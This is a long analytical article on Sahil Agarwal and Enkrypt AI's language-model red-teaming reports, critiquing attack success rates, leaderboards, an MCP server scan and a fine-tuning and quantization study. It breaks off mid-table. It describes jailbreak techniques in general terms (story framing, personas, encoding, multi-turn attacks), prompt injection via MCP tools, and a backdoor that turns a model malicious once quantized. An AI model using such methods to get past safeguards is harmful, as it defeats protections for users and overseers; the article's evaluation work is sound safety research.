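# Sahil Agarwal of Enkrypt AI on red-teaming and safety reports for language models

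## Sahil Agarwal's career and his views on enterprise AI risk

Sahil Agarwal is an applied mathematician who co-founded and runs Enkrypt AI, a company that attacks language models to find their weaknesses and sells software to contain those weaknesses. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Enkrypt AI's customers are businesses that want to build these models into their products or give them to employees, but worry about leaked data, offensive answers and lawsuits. Anaconda, which distributes software packages for data science and AI, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026.

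Most people who have heard of Agarwal probably know his name from news stories about two of his company's reports. According to the first, published in January 2025, the cheap and capable Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 11 times more likely than a rival from OpenAI to generate harmful output. According to the second, published in May 2025, the Pixtral models of the French company Mistral were 60 times more prone to produce child sexual exploitation material. Both ratios were easy to use in headlines, and Enkrypt AI's *Press releases, News Coverage and Awards* lists Axios, Euronews, ZDNet and TechRadar among the outlets that ran stories. Timing also helped, as the DeepSeek report appeared on the Friday of a week that had begun with a crash in technology shares, which the press blamed on DeepSeek-R1.

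### From encrypting models to attacking them

Agarwal has a first degree in mathematics and computing from the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati. The Org's *Sahil Agarwal*, an online profile, also lists research posts at Oxford, Cambridge and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, on subjects such as nonlinear dynamics and climate. His doctorate in applied mathematics is from Yale. In MLOps Weekly Podcast's *AI Security & Governance with Sahil Agarwal*, an interview that seems to date from early 2024, he said that his doctoral work involved developing algorithms for data from astrophysics and geophysics, and that an interest in the behavior of noise led him to privacy and security in machine learning.

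He then led AI work at a startup, Accrete AI, where he was Chief AI Officer, according to Anaconda's *Sahil Agarwal*. The startup's clients included the US Department of Defense and, as he recalled on the podcast, JPMorgan and Warner Music. He repeatedly ran into the same standoff there, because either the client had to hand over its sensitive data or the startup had to hand over its valuable model before the two could be used together.

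Enkrypt AI began as an answer to that standoff. Agarwal founded it with Prashanth Harshangi; Fund/Build/Scale reported that the two met as doctoral students at Yale. Most sources put the founding in 2022, though Agarwal's reference to "last year" on the podcast points to 2023. In August 2023, when he spoke to Kaleky (2023), in *Secure AI Model Deployment*, he was still focused on letting businesses use a model without giving away its developer's intellectual property. By early 2024 he was calling the company's name "probably a misnomer", since encryption had become only one of its methods. One customer, which was seeking clearance to work with the federal government, wanted models on employees' laptops to stop working when a laptop left the United States. Employees could already be fired for taking one abroad, but the customer had no way to enforce the rule beyond trusting them.

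Enkrypt AI raised a $2.35 million seed round led by Boldcap in February 2024. KMWorld's *$2.35M funding supercharges Enkrypt AI’s GenAI and LLM security platform* described its product at the time, Sentry, as a control layer between models and their users. Testing became more prominent that spring, with a public leaderboard of model safety and a study of how customizing a model weakens it. In Business of Tech's *The Future of AI Security*, Agarwal described the resulting approach as a loop: simulate attacks on a system, fix or contain the problems they reveal, monitor the system in use, and feed the findings into the next round of attacks. Anaconda (2026) announced its purchase of the company on August 4, 2026, and kept the existing products on sale.

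### The vocabulary of the tests

A language model with only its main training may answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't prevent every harmful response. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. For instance, an attacker might present the request as a scene in a novel or spread it over several innocent-looking questions.

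Red-teaming means attacking a model as an adversary would to find out how it fails. In the automated version, a tester sends the model a large set of attack prompts, and a person or another model judges whether each answer is safe. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that produce an unsafe answer, so 45 unsafe answers to 100 prompts make a rate of 45%. The rate depends on the prompts and the judge as much as on the model, and cleverer prompts or a stricter judge will raise it. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if both were given the same test. Even then, the rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter harmful output, because they mostly aren't trying to attack the model.

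A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks requests, answers or both and blocks unsafe ones. A company can therefore put one around a model that it did not build and cannot alter. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) anyone can download, run and change. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can tighten the safety training for every customer at once, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

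### Working around a model that will sometimes fail

Much of what Agarwal recommends follows from a premise he set out on the podcast in early 2024, that nobody can make a language model fail-safe from the inside. He and the host, Simba Khadder, were discussing hallucination, the field's word for fluent but false statements. Khadder suggested that the problem might have no solution, and Agarwal agreed. He reasoned that language models imitate people, and you can't stop people from saying whatever they are able to say. In his view, a company can instead check the output from outside, against either the documents it gave the model or its own picture of the world. He recalled that a carmaker's chatbot (Chevrolet's, he thought) had recommended buying a Tesla. For tasks with few, clearly defined answers, he would still use older kinds of machine learning, which can't go off topic.

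The comparison with people is loose, and it doesn't show that error rates can't fall a long way. But his practical advice holds even if they do, as long as they stay above zero and some errors are expensive. His own company was advertising a large reduction at the time. Shibu (2024), in *Two Yale PhDs Are Trying to Make AI Hallucinate 10x Less*, reported the founders' claim to have cut hallucinations and vulnerabilities from 6% to 0.6%, but didn't explain how they had measured either figure.

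Agarwal thinks the seriousness of a model's failure depends on what the model is used for. "The positive side of hallucination is creativity," he said in MediaPost's *No, You're Not Hallucinating, But Now There's A Leaderboard For That* (2024), but he added that in finance, life science or national elections it becomes one of the worst effects of AI. He applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1 a year later, when an Enkrypt AI report found the model weak in nearly every category. In the press release for that report, *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), he said the model "may be viable for narrowly scoped applications" with guardrails and continuous monitoring. Some Asian governments were moving to ban DeepSeek over privacy at the time, but Agarwal called for safeguards rather than a ban.

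Bias is the failure that he ties most closely to the law. According to the same press release, discriminatory output could violate the EU AI Act and the US Fair Housing Act when a business uses the model in finance, hiring or healthcare. The legal risk arises when a firm lets such output shape a decision about a real person, not when a model fails a bias test. On the podcast, he had said that models used in hiring and education directly affect people's lives, so humans have to stay behind them and make the decisions.

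He has also argued repeatedly that safety and innovation don't compete. He said so to the magazine Entrepreneur in May 2024, in an interview that a news blog reprinted as *OpenAI Resignations* (2024), and in January 2025 he said that "AI safety must evolve alongside innovation, not as an afterthought." The argument is strongest for the companies he sells to. On Business of Tech he described firms that spend heavily on AI projects that never reach production because nobody has settled the security and compliance questions. For these firms, safety work helps get the product released. The argument applies less clearly to a laboratory racing to release its next model, since each week of testing delays the release. The Entrepreneur interview was prompted by the departure from OpenAI of Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety team and complained that the company was putting products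 ahead of safety.

### Regulation and long-term risk

Agarwal's remarks on regulation come mostly from the podcast, and he offered them as a personal view. He thought governments were writing AI rules out of fear, because most people don't understand how the models work and imagine that they are about to become artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. He did not expect that within five years. He also thought slow lawmaking left companies uncertain, which was one reason so few projects had reached production. Some of the security chiefs he spoke to were confining AI to a small sandbox until the rules became clear, while others were telling their staff to go ahead and sort out compliance later. By 2026 his company was selling software that converts the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST into automatic controls.

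Agarwal said little about long-term danger. He told Entrepreneur in May 2024 that he did not see the risk as coming from a superintelligent being, since systems like ChatGPT weren't really reasoning. He worried instead that each new ability, such as handling images or video, opened new routes to biased and toxic output. His argument about reasoning has not lasted, because developers have since trained models to work through problems step by step, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which his own company was comparing eight months later. The five-year forecast runs until early 2029 and looks much less certain than when he made it. By January 2025 his public warnings were also graver and included cybercriminals, disinformation networks and people with "biochemical warfare ambitions", though these dangers still involve a person misusing a model. These sources do not cover what he thinks about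 AI systems escaping human control.

### Open weights and who sets the rules

In August 2026 Agarwal and Anaconda's chief executive, David DeSanto, co-signed an essay about the sale. In it Anaconda argued for open-weight models on the ground that a business using one can set safeguards to suit its own purposes instead of inheriting somebody else's defaults. The wish is reasonable, since a hospital and a video-game studio need different rules about descriptions of injuries. But the argument doesn't apply only to open weights, because a company can also put its own guardrail around a closed model, and Enkrypt AI sells such guardrails to businesses that use ChatGPT. Open weights add the ability to run the model on one's own machines and to change its behavior by further training.

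In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected that users of DeepSeek's model can alter its safety mechanisms along with everything else. Agarwal and DeSanto conceded a milder version of this point, writing that the flexibility "can also introduce unexpected safety or security issues". Their essay is about careful companies, which gain control over their own safeguards, but the same flexibility lets malicious users remove safeguards.

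### Agents and the scan of 25,000 servers

From 2025 on, Agarwal shifted his attention from what models write to what they do. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, choosing as it goes whether to search a database, send an email or run a command. Enkrypt AI launched a security product for agents in April 2025. In a December post signed by Agarwal, Enkrypt AI (2025) described agents as the problem it had been building around for years. In the 2026 essay, his fears include a doctored image that redirects an agent's tools, a faked voice that triggers an approval, and one bad instruction that ends in a wire transfer.

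Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes MCP as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of these tools. When Anaconda announced the sale, it said Enkrypt AI had scanned 25,000 MCP servers, covering more than 268,000 tools, in two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities affecting 73% of the servers, or about eight per affected server.

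Anaconda did not define "vulnerability" or break the total down by severity. The nearest thing to a definition comes from a smaller scan ten months earlier. In Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company reported an average of 5.2 vulnerabilities per server, close enough to the later figure to suggest similar counting, and sorted them into types:

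| Type of weakness | Share of servers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 41% | The server does not check who may use or see what |
| Possible prompt injection | 35% | Outside text reaches the agent and could carry hidden instructions |
| Command injection | 28% | An attacker can slip system commands into an ordinary request |
| Network security issues | 23% | Unencrypted or unprotected connections |
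| Path traversal | 19% | A request can reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Resource exhaustion | 15% | One request can overload the server |

These vulnerabilities differ greatly in severity. Command injection can give an attacker control of a whole machine. Missing authentication is serious on a server open to the internet but much less so on one running on a personal laptop, and Censys notes that MCP servers are generally meant to run locally or inside a trusted network. The protocol makes authentication optional, according to VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, so a scanner that counts its absence as a vulnerability will find vulnerabilities nearly everywhere. In the 2025 scan, 32% of servers had at least one critical flaw, but no comparable figure for critical flaws was given with the 73%.

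*Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser at the security firm Trend Micro, shows how much the counting rule matters. They had an AI agent search the code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and it flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. They told the same model to remove its own mistakes, which left just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which kept 438. They read those 438 themselves and confirmed 93, about 4% of the sample. Over half of the 438 were rejected because the model had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the code already allowed users to do so. Oliveira and Fiser had also decided beforehand not to count missing authentication. They estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the servers were exploitable. That range is rough because they applied a share of flagged flaws to a number of servers.

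The 4% doesn't automatically apply to Enkrypt AI's scanner, which is a different tool. The company claims no false positives among its critical findings but doesn't describe how it checked. Some of its findings hold up. A Kubernetes server that it singled out in 2025 for 13 critical command injections appears to be one that Oliveira and Fiser also list as exploitable. Another vendor, PointGuard AI, reported a total near Enkrypt AI's in *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers*, grading 67% of 36,527 servers D or F, but it also relied on automated scanning. The 73% is best taken as the share of servers on which a scanner flagged something. The share that an attacker could exploit is likely much lower, and on Oliveira and Fiser's evidence it could be a tenth as large.

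### Patches, and trust before release

Agarwal and DeSanto concluded from the scan that "you cannot just patch your way out of AI risk." They wrote that an exposure nobody has fully understood has no patch. This is a fair point about models. A programmer can find the faulty line in ordinary software, correct it and test the correction, but a model's behavior is spread over billions of parameters, and training it to refuse one jailbreak doesn't ensure that it will refuse the next. The point applies less well to the scan, because the flaws in MCP servers are mostly faults in ordinary code, and Enkrypt AI itself had estimated that fixing the Kubernetes server would take about two hours.

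The essay and the press release also share the line "Trust can't be added after an agent ships." This is consistent with selling guardrails for models that somebody else has already finished, because the agent ships later than the model. A company builds an agent by adding tools, permissions and filters to a model. Before release, it can red-team the combination, remove tools the agent doesn't need, install guardrails and test again. Some of those choices are hard to make afterwards. If an agent has the authority to move money, filtering its text is a poor substitute for having withheld that authority, and no product bought later will produce records of what the agent did last month.

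Taken literally, the line is still too strong, because late protection is much better than none, even if it is worse than early protection. Enkrypt AI also sells protection for agents already in use, including a gateway that can block attacks on a server while its owner repairs it. DeSanto's own pitch in the press release was that enterprises are already running systems with exploitable flaws.

### A tester that sells the remedy

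Enkrypt AI tends to end its reports by recommending the kind of product it sells. On the day it published its findings on DeepSeek-R1, Enkrypt AI (2025) introduced its own "safety aligned" version of the model. Its 2025 post on MCP servers also launched its MCP scanner. This is worrying even if nobody invented any results. A tester must choose which model to attack, which prompts to use, how to define harm, which competitor to use for comparison, and which of the resulting ratios to put in the title. Many different choices are defensible, and a company that profits from alarm has a reason to pick the more alarming option each time.

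The best reply is that others have found much the same. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* noted that Enkrypt's findings matched those of Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers had jailbroken the model into explaining how to make a Molotov cocktail. Palo Alto Networks also sells security, which weakens its support. The research organization FAR.AI provides better evidence. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and found them brittle. A simpler defense is that somebody has to pay for this work, and a security firm with customers has the skills and the motive to do it.

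The reply supports the general finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. It gives much weaker support to the "11 times" figure, because a ratio of two attack success rates depends on the prompts and the judge used, and neither Palo Alto Networks nor FAR.AI repeated Enkrypt AI's test.

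## The 2024 fine-tuning and quantization study and the safety leaderboard

Enkrypt AI had been publishing attack success rates for nine months before its report on DeepSeek-R1. It began in April 2024 with a research paper on how a model's safety changes when a business adapts it. Drawing on the paper, Agarwal told MediaPost that even when enterprises see a flaw and fine-tune a model, the risk increases. In May the company added a public leaderboard to help businesses choose a model.

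### Two ways to adapt a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A bank might train a chat model on thousands of questions paired with the right database queries until it writes such queries reliably. This training changes some of the parameters that the model's refusals depend on, and the dataset contains nothing that would preserve those refusals.

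Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters, takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, describes the common method. The software splits the parameters into blocks and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every number lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each number to the nearest entry on a short list. Eight bits allow 256 entries, four bits allow 16, and two bits allow only four, so a 2-bit copy is a very crude version of the original.

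Kumar, Kumar, Agarwal and Harshangi (2024), in *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*, tested whether fine-tuning or quantization makes a model easier to jailbreak. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list that includes requests for a bomb-making tutorial and instructions for mail fraud. OpenAI's GPT-4o put each request to the target model and rewrote the prompt after every refusal. It also judged whether the target had complied. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times.

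The main results in the version of September 2024 concern two Llama models:

| Model tested | Attack success rate | Equivalent out of 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 64% | 32 |
| Two fine-tuned versions of it | 100% | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, as released | 62% | 31 |
| Fine-tuned for database queries | 68% | 34 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 44% | 22 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 50% | 25 |
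| Quantized to 2 bits | 96% | 48 |

The April version claimed that fine-tuning and quantization both reduce jailbreak resistance "significantly". By September, Kumar and colleagues called the effect of quantization variable, which matches their results. The correction didn't spread widely. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from the same month, cited the study for the view that quantization may worsen the vulnerabilities. A year later, *AQUA-LLM* (2025) cited it as showing that combining the two practices does harm, although the only quantized models listed in the September version are copies of Meta's own chat models, with no further fine-tuning.

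### How much the comparisons can support

Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points. The database fine-tune therefore made Llama-3-8B worse by the equivalent of three requests, and an attacker that writes new prompts each time could easily gain or lose three by luck. Repeating the test three times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make the 50 requests more representative. The rise from 64% to 100%, or 18 requests, is far too large to dismiss as luck, and the jump to 96% at 2 bits is also too large.

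The bigger problem is the baseline for the fine-tuned models. The study compares CodeLlama, a programming model, with the chat version of Llama 2. But CodeLlama was built from the Llama 2 base model, which never received the chat version's safety training, so fine-tuning can't have removed that training from CodeLlama. The makers of Dolphin, another family on the list, deliberately removed refusals from the training data. Even the meaning of the 100% results depends on which model was fine-tuned. The two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the list are Hermes-3 and LongWriter. If their makers started from Meta's base model, as makers of chat models often do, the gap reflects missing safety training rather than damage to it.

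The failure rate also can't rise above 100%, so if a model already fails on all 50 requests, the test can't show whether a later change made it less safe.

The fine-tune for database queries looks most like something a business would do, and it produced the smallest of these increases. The study's evidence is therefore weakest for the customers Agarwal was warning.

The 8-bit copy is closer to the original than the 4-bit copy, but its success rate changed by 18 points, compared with 12 for the 4-bit copy. If lost precision were the only cause, the 4-bit copy's rate should have changed more. The discrepancy could be due to chance or to differences in the test setup. Kumar and colleagues ran all the quantization experiments on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and ran the models they downloaded in ordinary form on a rented server with an Nvidia graphics card. The unquantized Llama-3-8B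 would have filled the Apple computer's memory by itself, so it probably ran on the server. Different software and default settings could have changed the results for several requests. I would put weight on the 2-bit result and very little on the apparent improvement at 4 and 8 bits.

### A guardrail that stopped everything

Kumar and colleagues then repeated the attacks with Enkrypt AI's own guardrail in place, and the success rate fell to 0% on all 26 models. The guardrail stopped 67% of the attacks before the model answered, and the rest failed later.

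A filter that blocked every message would also score 0%, so the figure means little without the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocked. Enkrypt AI came close to supplying that share a year later. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, again including Agarwal and Harshangi, tested the company's guardrail and its competitors on both attacks and harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts were everyday requests, and others were "pseudo-harmful", meaning they sound dangerous but aren't, like many questions about medicine or law.

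They reported the results as F1 scores, which need some unpacking. F1 combines precision (how many of the items given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the items that deserve the label get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test set contains only harmless prompts, every prompt labeled harmless deserves the label, so precision is 1. The recall, which is then the share of prompts let through, works out as F1 / (2 − F1). The same reasoning gives the share of attacks caught in a set made up only of attacks. The descriptions of the datasets suggest that most of them are one-sided in this way, and on that assumption the scores of Enkrypt AI's guardrail translate as follows:

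| Test set | Contents | F1 | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRobots | Everyday requests | 0.982 | 4% wrongly blocked |
| Arena | Everyday requests | 0.976 | 5% wrongly blocked |
| PHTest | Pseudo-harmful prompts | 0.920 | 15% wrongly blocked |
| GuardrailsAI | Pseudo-harmful prompts | 0.864 | 24% wrongly blocked |
| SAGE | Attacks | 0.904 | 18% missed |
| WildJailbreak | Attacks | 0.843 | 27% missed |

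These are respectable scores for a filter that takes about 0.05 seconds. NeMo Guard, an open-source competitor, beat it on PHTest and on both attack sets in the table, but took between 0.7 and 1 second. Both kinds of test are needed because a filter that lets nearly everything through can still do well on PHTest. Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest but 0.010 on SAGE.

Still, the guardrail missed about 18% of the attacks in one collection and 27% in another in the 2025 tests, whereas no attack succeeded in the 2024 test. Both results can be true, because the 2024 test began from 50 blatant requests and counted an attack as a success only if the model also complied. Enkrypt AI may also have changed the product between the tests. But a buyer should plan around the 2025 numbers. Even these include two sets of attacks that Kumar and colleagues assembled for the paper, on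 which the company's guardrail earned its two best attack scores, 1.000 and 0.986. They conclude that tighter security usually reduces usability, which the 0% figure from 2024 did not take into account.

### What later research found

Other researchers have made a better case against fine-tuning than Enkrypt AI did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) traces the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety to work by Qi and colleagues in 2023, before Enkrypt AI's paper, and collects the explanations offered since. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so it is easy to disrupt. Another is that safety behavior is encoded in a small share of the parameters.

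How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety depends heavily on the data. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier experimenters selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and fine-tuning on these degraded safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a similar filter to choose data for models that take sound as input, and jailbreak rates rose from single digits to as high as 87.12%. That is close to a worst case because the filter looks for the most damaging harmless data, and a company's own customer-service transcripts would probably do less harm.

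Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also treat the loss of safety as established, but they found that its size varied surprisingly. Seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup shifted the safety test results. This variation is another reason to ignore a difference of three requests, and it suggests that a company can't rely on someone else's measurement of a similar model.

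Later work on quantization supports the September version over the April one. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that quantization generally degrades safety, though moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that the direction of the effect depends on the model. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests less often than the original, the same direction Enkrypt AI saw in Llama-3-8B. But a 4-bit build of the same model also refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so the lower compliance rate may partly reflect more refusals overall. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B complied with more harmful requests after quantization and refused fewer safe ones.

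These effects are accidental, but Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can also produce one deliberately. They fine-tuned a model to misbehave and calculated how far each parameter could move and still round to the same value. They then retrained the model to behave well while keeping every parameter within its range. The resulting model looked safe at full precision but became malicious once a user quantized it. One programming model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time at 8 bits. Enkrypt AI's advice that businesses test the exact copy they are going to run applies to both accidental and deliberate effects.

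### The leaderboard and its first formula

Enkrypt AI (2024) launched its LLM Safety Leaderboard on May 6, 2024, ranking 36 large language models. Agarwal told VentureBeat that risk and governance teams would use it to decide which models their product teams could use. He said they previously had only public performance benchmarks.

The risk score was a plain average. As Enkrypt AI's *What is Risk Score?* explains, each model received a failure rate in each of four categories: jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first with this calculation:

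(0 + 38.27 + 21.78 + 0.86) / 4 = 15.23

The safest model on the list gave biased answers in more than a third of the bias tests, and bias accounts for 9.57 of its 15.23 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, in tenth place with 34.83, is a more extreme case. VentureBeat reported that it gave unfair answers over 90% of the time in the bias tests but did decently in the others. A bias score of 90 contributes 22.5 points to the average, so the other three categories must have averaged about 16 or less. Haiku may have been a good choice for a tool that summarizes engineering manuals, but its total badly understated the problem for one that screens job applicants.

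The bias percentage depends heavily on method. According to MediaPost, an Enkrypt AI algorithm generates the prompts, and each answer is then rated positive or negative. Haiku's rate of over 90% is startling for a mainstream model, but the total alone can't show whether Haiku was badly biased or whether the prompts forced a choice between stereotypes and the scoring counted most choices as biased.

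### The later scores

Enkrypt AI later replaced the formula. A 2025 copy of its *Safety Leaderboard* averages five tests instead of four: bias, harmful content, toxicity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge) and insecure code. The company calls the result the NIST Risk Score, after the agency whose list of AI risks it follows. Scores from the two periods aren't comparable because the tests differ.

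It also converts the score into a rating out of 5. A score of 0 earns a 5, a score of 25 earns a 3, and a score of 62.5 earns a 0, which gives a straight line:

rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score

Suppose a hypothetical model helps with half of the CBRN attacks and resists everything else, while another helps with a tenth of the attacks in every category. Both would have an average of 10 and a rating of 4.2, though few people worried about chemical weapons would consider them equally safe.

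A second score weights the tests by a list of the top ten security risks for language-model applications, published by OWASP, a software security organization. Enkrypt AI gives the first risk on the list a weight of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. It then adds up the weights of all the risks that a test touches. Bias touches prompt injection (10) and data poisoning (7), for a total of 17. Insecure code touches three risks and gets 18. The other three tests get 10 each, so the score is:

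(17 × bias + 10 × harmful content + 10 × toxicity + 10 × CBRN + 18 × insecure code) / 65

Under this formula, help with weapons of mass destruction counts for 15% of the total and insecure code for 28%. The weights depend on how many entries a test resembles on a list written for application security, and on where those entries rank, rather than on how much harm a failure would do. The imaginary model above would see its score improve from 10 to 7.7, while the score of a model that failed half of the insecure-code tests and no others would worsen from 10 to 13.8.

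In *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025), Enkrypt AI criticized Microsoft's safety leaderboard for treating all violations equally, omitting confidence intervals, and using only direct requests without jailbreaks. These are good criticisms, but the first also applies to Enkrypt AI, whose NIST score is an unweighted average of success rates. Its explanation of the scores doesn't mention a margin of error either.

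By 2026 the leaderboard had grown from 36 models to more than 200, according to Enkrypt AI, and was still free. In November the company's website advertised four risk scores and continuously updated data. The company's risk scores also appear on the model pages of Kilo Code, a coding tool. In July 2026 Enkrypt AI's documentation page, *LLM Safety Leaderboard*, still described the original average of jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity, so readers who look up a score may find the wrong formula.

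### Pricing a jailbreak

FAR.AI launched a rival leaderboard in July 2026 that instead measures the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, such as assigning the model a persona or encoding the request. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in a single field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tried the attacks on a few requests first and eliminated most of them before the full test.

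The four companies' flagship models fell into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. Finding no working attack in 1,000 random attempts limits how common such attacks can be, though it doesn't prove that none exist. That limit sets a minimum expected cost for finding one by random search.

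For someone worried about deliberate misuse, this is a better measure than an average, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can reuse it. A model may resist nearly all of a tester's prompts and still have a reliable weakness that costs $58 to find. Timm and colleagues also checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where there was none and missed 23.6% of the real ones, so their counts are more likely too low than too high.

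However, Timm and colleagues left a large gap in the method by excluding attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which is how Enkrypt AI's attacker worked in 2024. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health." The ranking also doesn't cover bias or toxicity, which are the more likely failures in a bank's chatbot.

Attack success rates can change sharply when the attacker adapts. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested 15 models with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reported that the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34% to 8%. The two rates differed by more than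 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, so ranking them by one type of attack would mislead a buyer who faces the other.

Scores also change when the model stays the same. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where a higher score means a safer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano scored 91.49 in May, 74.73 in June and 91.68 in August. Claude Haiku 4.5's score also fell and recovered over those months, but by less. F5 Labs adds new attacks to its test over time, and a change in the test is a more likely cause than two companies weakening and then repairing their models at the same time. The Cloud Security Alliance has also changed its scorecard, cutting the weight of security from 25% to 20% and adding a category for agents that exceed their authority.

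Rankings vary less between leaderboards at the top and bottom than in the middle. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, matching FAR.AI's result with a different set of attacks. A buyer can take such agreement seriously, but a gap of a few points on any one leaderboard, including Enkrypt AI's, is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

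## The January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 as an open-weight model. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time, in mathematics and competitive programming. It reportedly cost about $6 million to train, while Cisco put the usual cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions.

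Businesses could download R1 as soon as it was released, and Cisco's researchers said there had been little discussion of its security. Enkrypt AI's report helped fill that gap on January 31, within two weeks of the release.

### The five tests

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives an attack success rate for each of five tests:

| Test | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Ask the model to link jobs, qualities or emotions with groups defined by religion, race, gender or health | 83% |
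| Insecure code | Ask for malicious software in various programming languages, or for copies of known malware signatures | 78% |
| Harmful content | Hide a harmful request in a story, or keep rewriting it in response to the model's answers | 45% |
| CBRN | Put malicious questions about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity | 13% |
| Toxicity | Give the model the start of an offensive passage to complete | 6.68% |

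Enkrypt AI rated all five risks "HIGH", although the rates range from under 7% to 83%. A table on its web page for the report, *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), also lists R1 as "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured.

The CBRN label is misleading, because Enkrypt AI defined its test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The 13% figure therefore doesn't cover nuclear or radiological weapons, and some of the successes may have been answers about hacking.

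Enkrypt AI printed one sample exchange per test, and several are weaker than the ratings suggest. The CBRN sample explains how a chemical weapon damages DNA, a subject Computer Weekly noted that scientists have studied for years. It is textbook toxicology and contains nothing about making the substance. The insecure-code sample is an MS-DOS-era programming technique used by both viruses and ordinary utilities. In the toxicity sample, R1 swears only when repeating the prompt.

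The bias sample is more troubling. It requires the model to decide which of two job applicants should get a senior post and which a menial one, and R1 invented a background for each that fitted an ethnic stereotype. But this kind of question also inflates the rate, because a model that chose at random would match the stereotype half the time. If most of the bias prompts force such a choice, 83% should be compared with 50%, not zero.

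These five samples come from presumably hundreds of answers, and a company might have good reasons to hold back its worst examples. But the samples show that some of the answers counted as successes would have helped an attacker very little.

### Where "11 times" comes from

The text of the report gives R1's results as percentages and its rivals' results as ratios. Dividing one by the other recovers the rivals' approximate rates:

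| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3 Opus |
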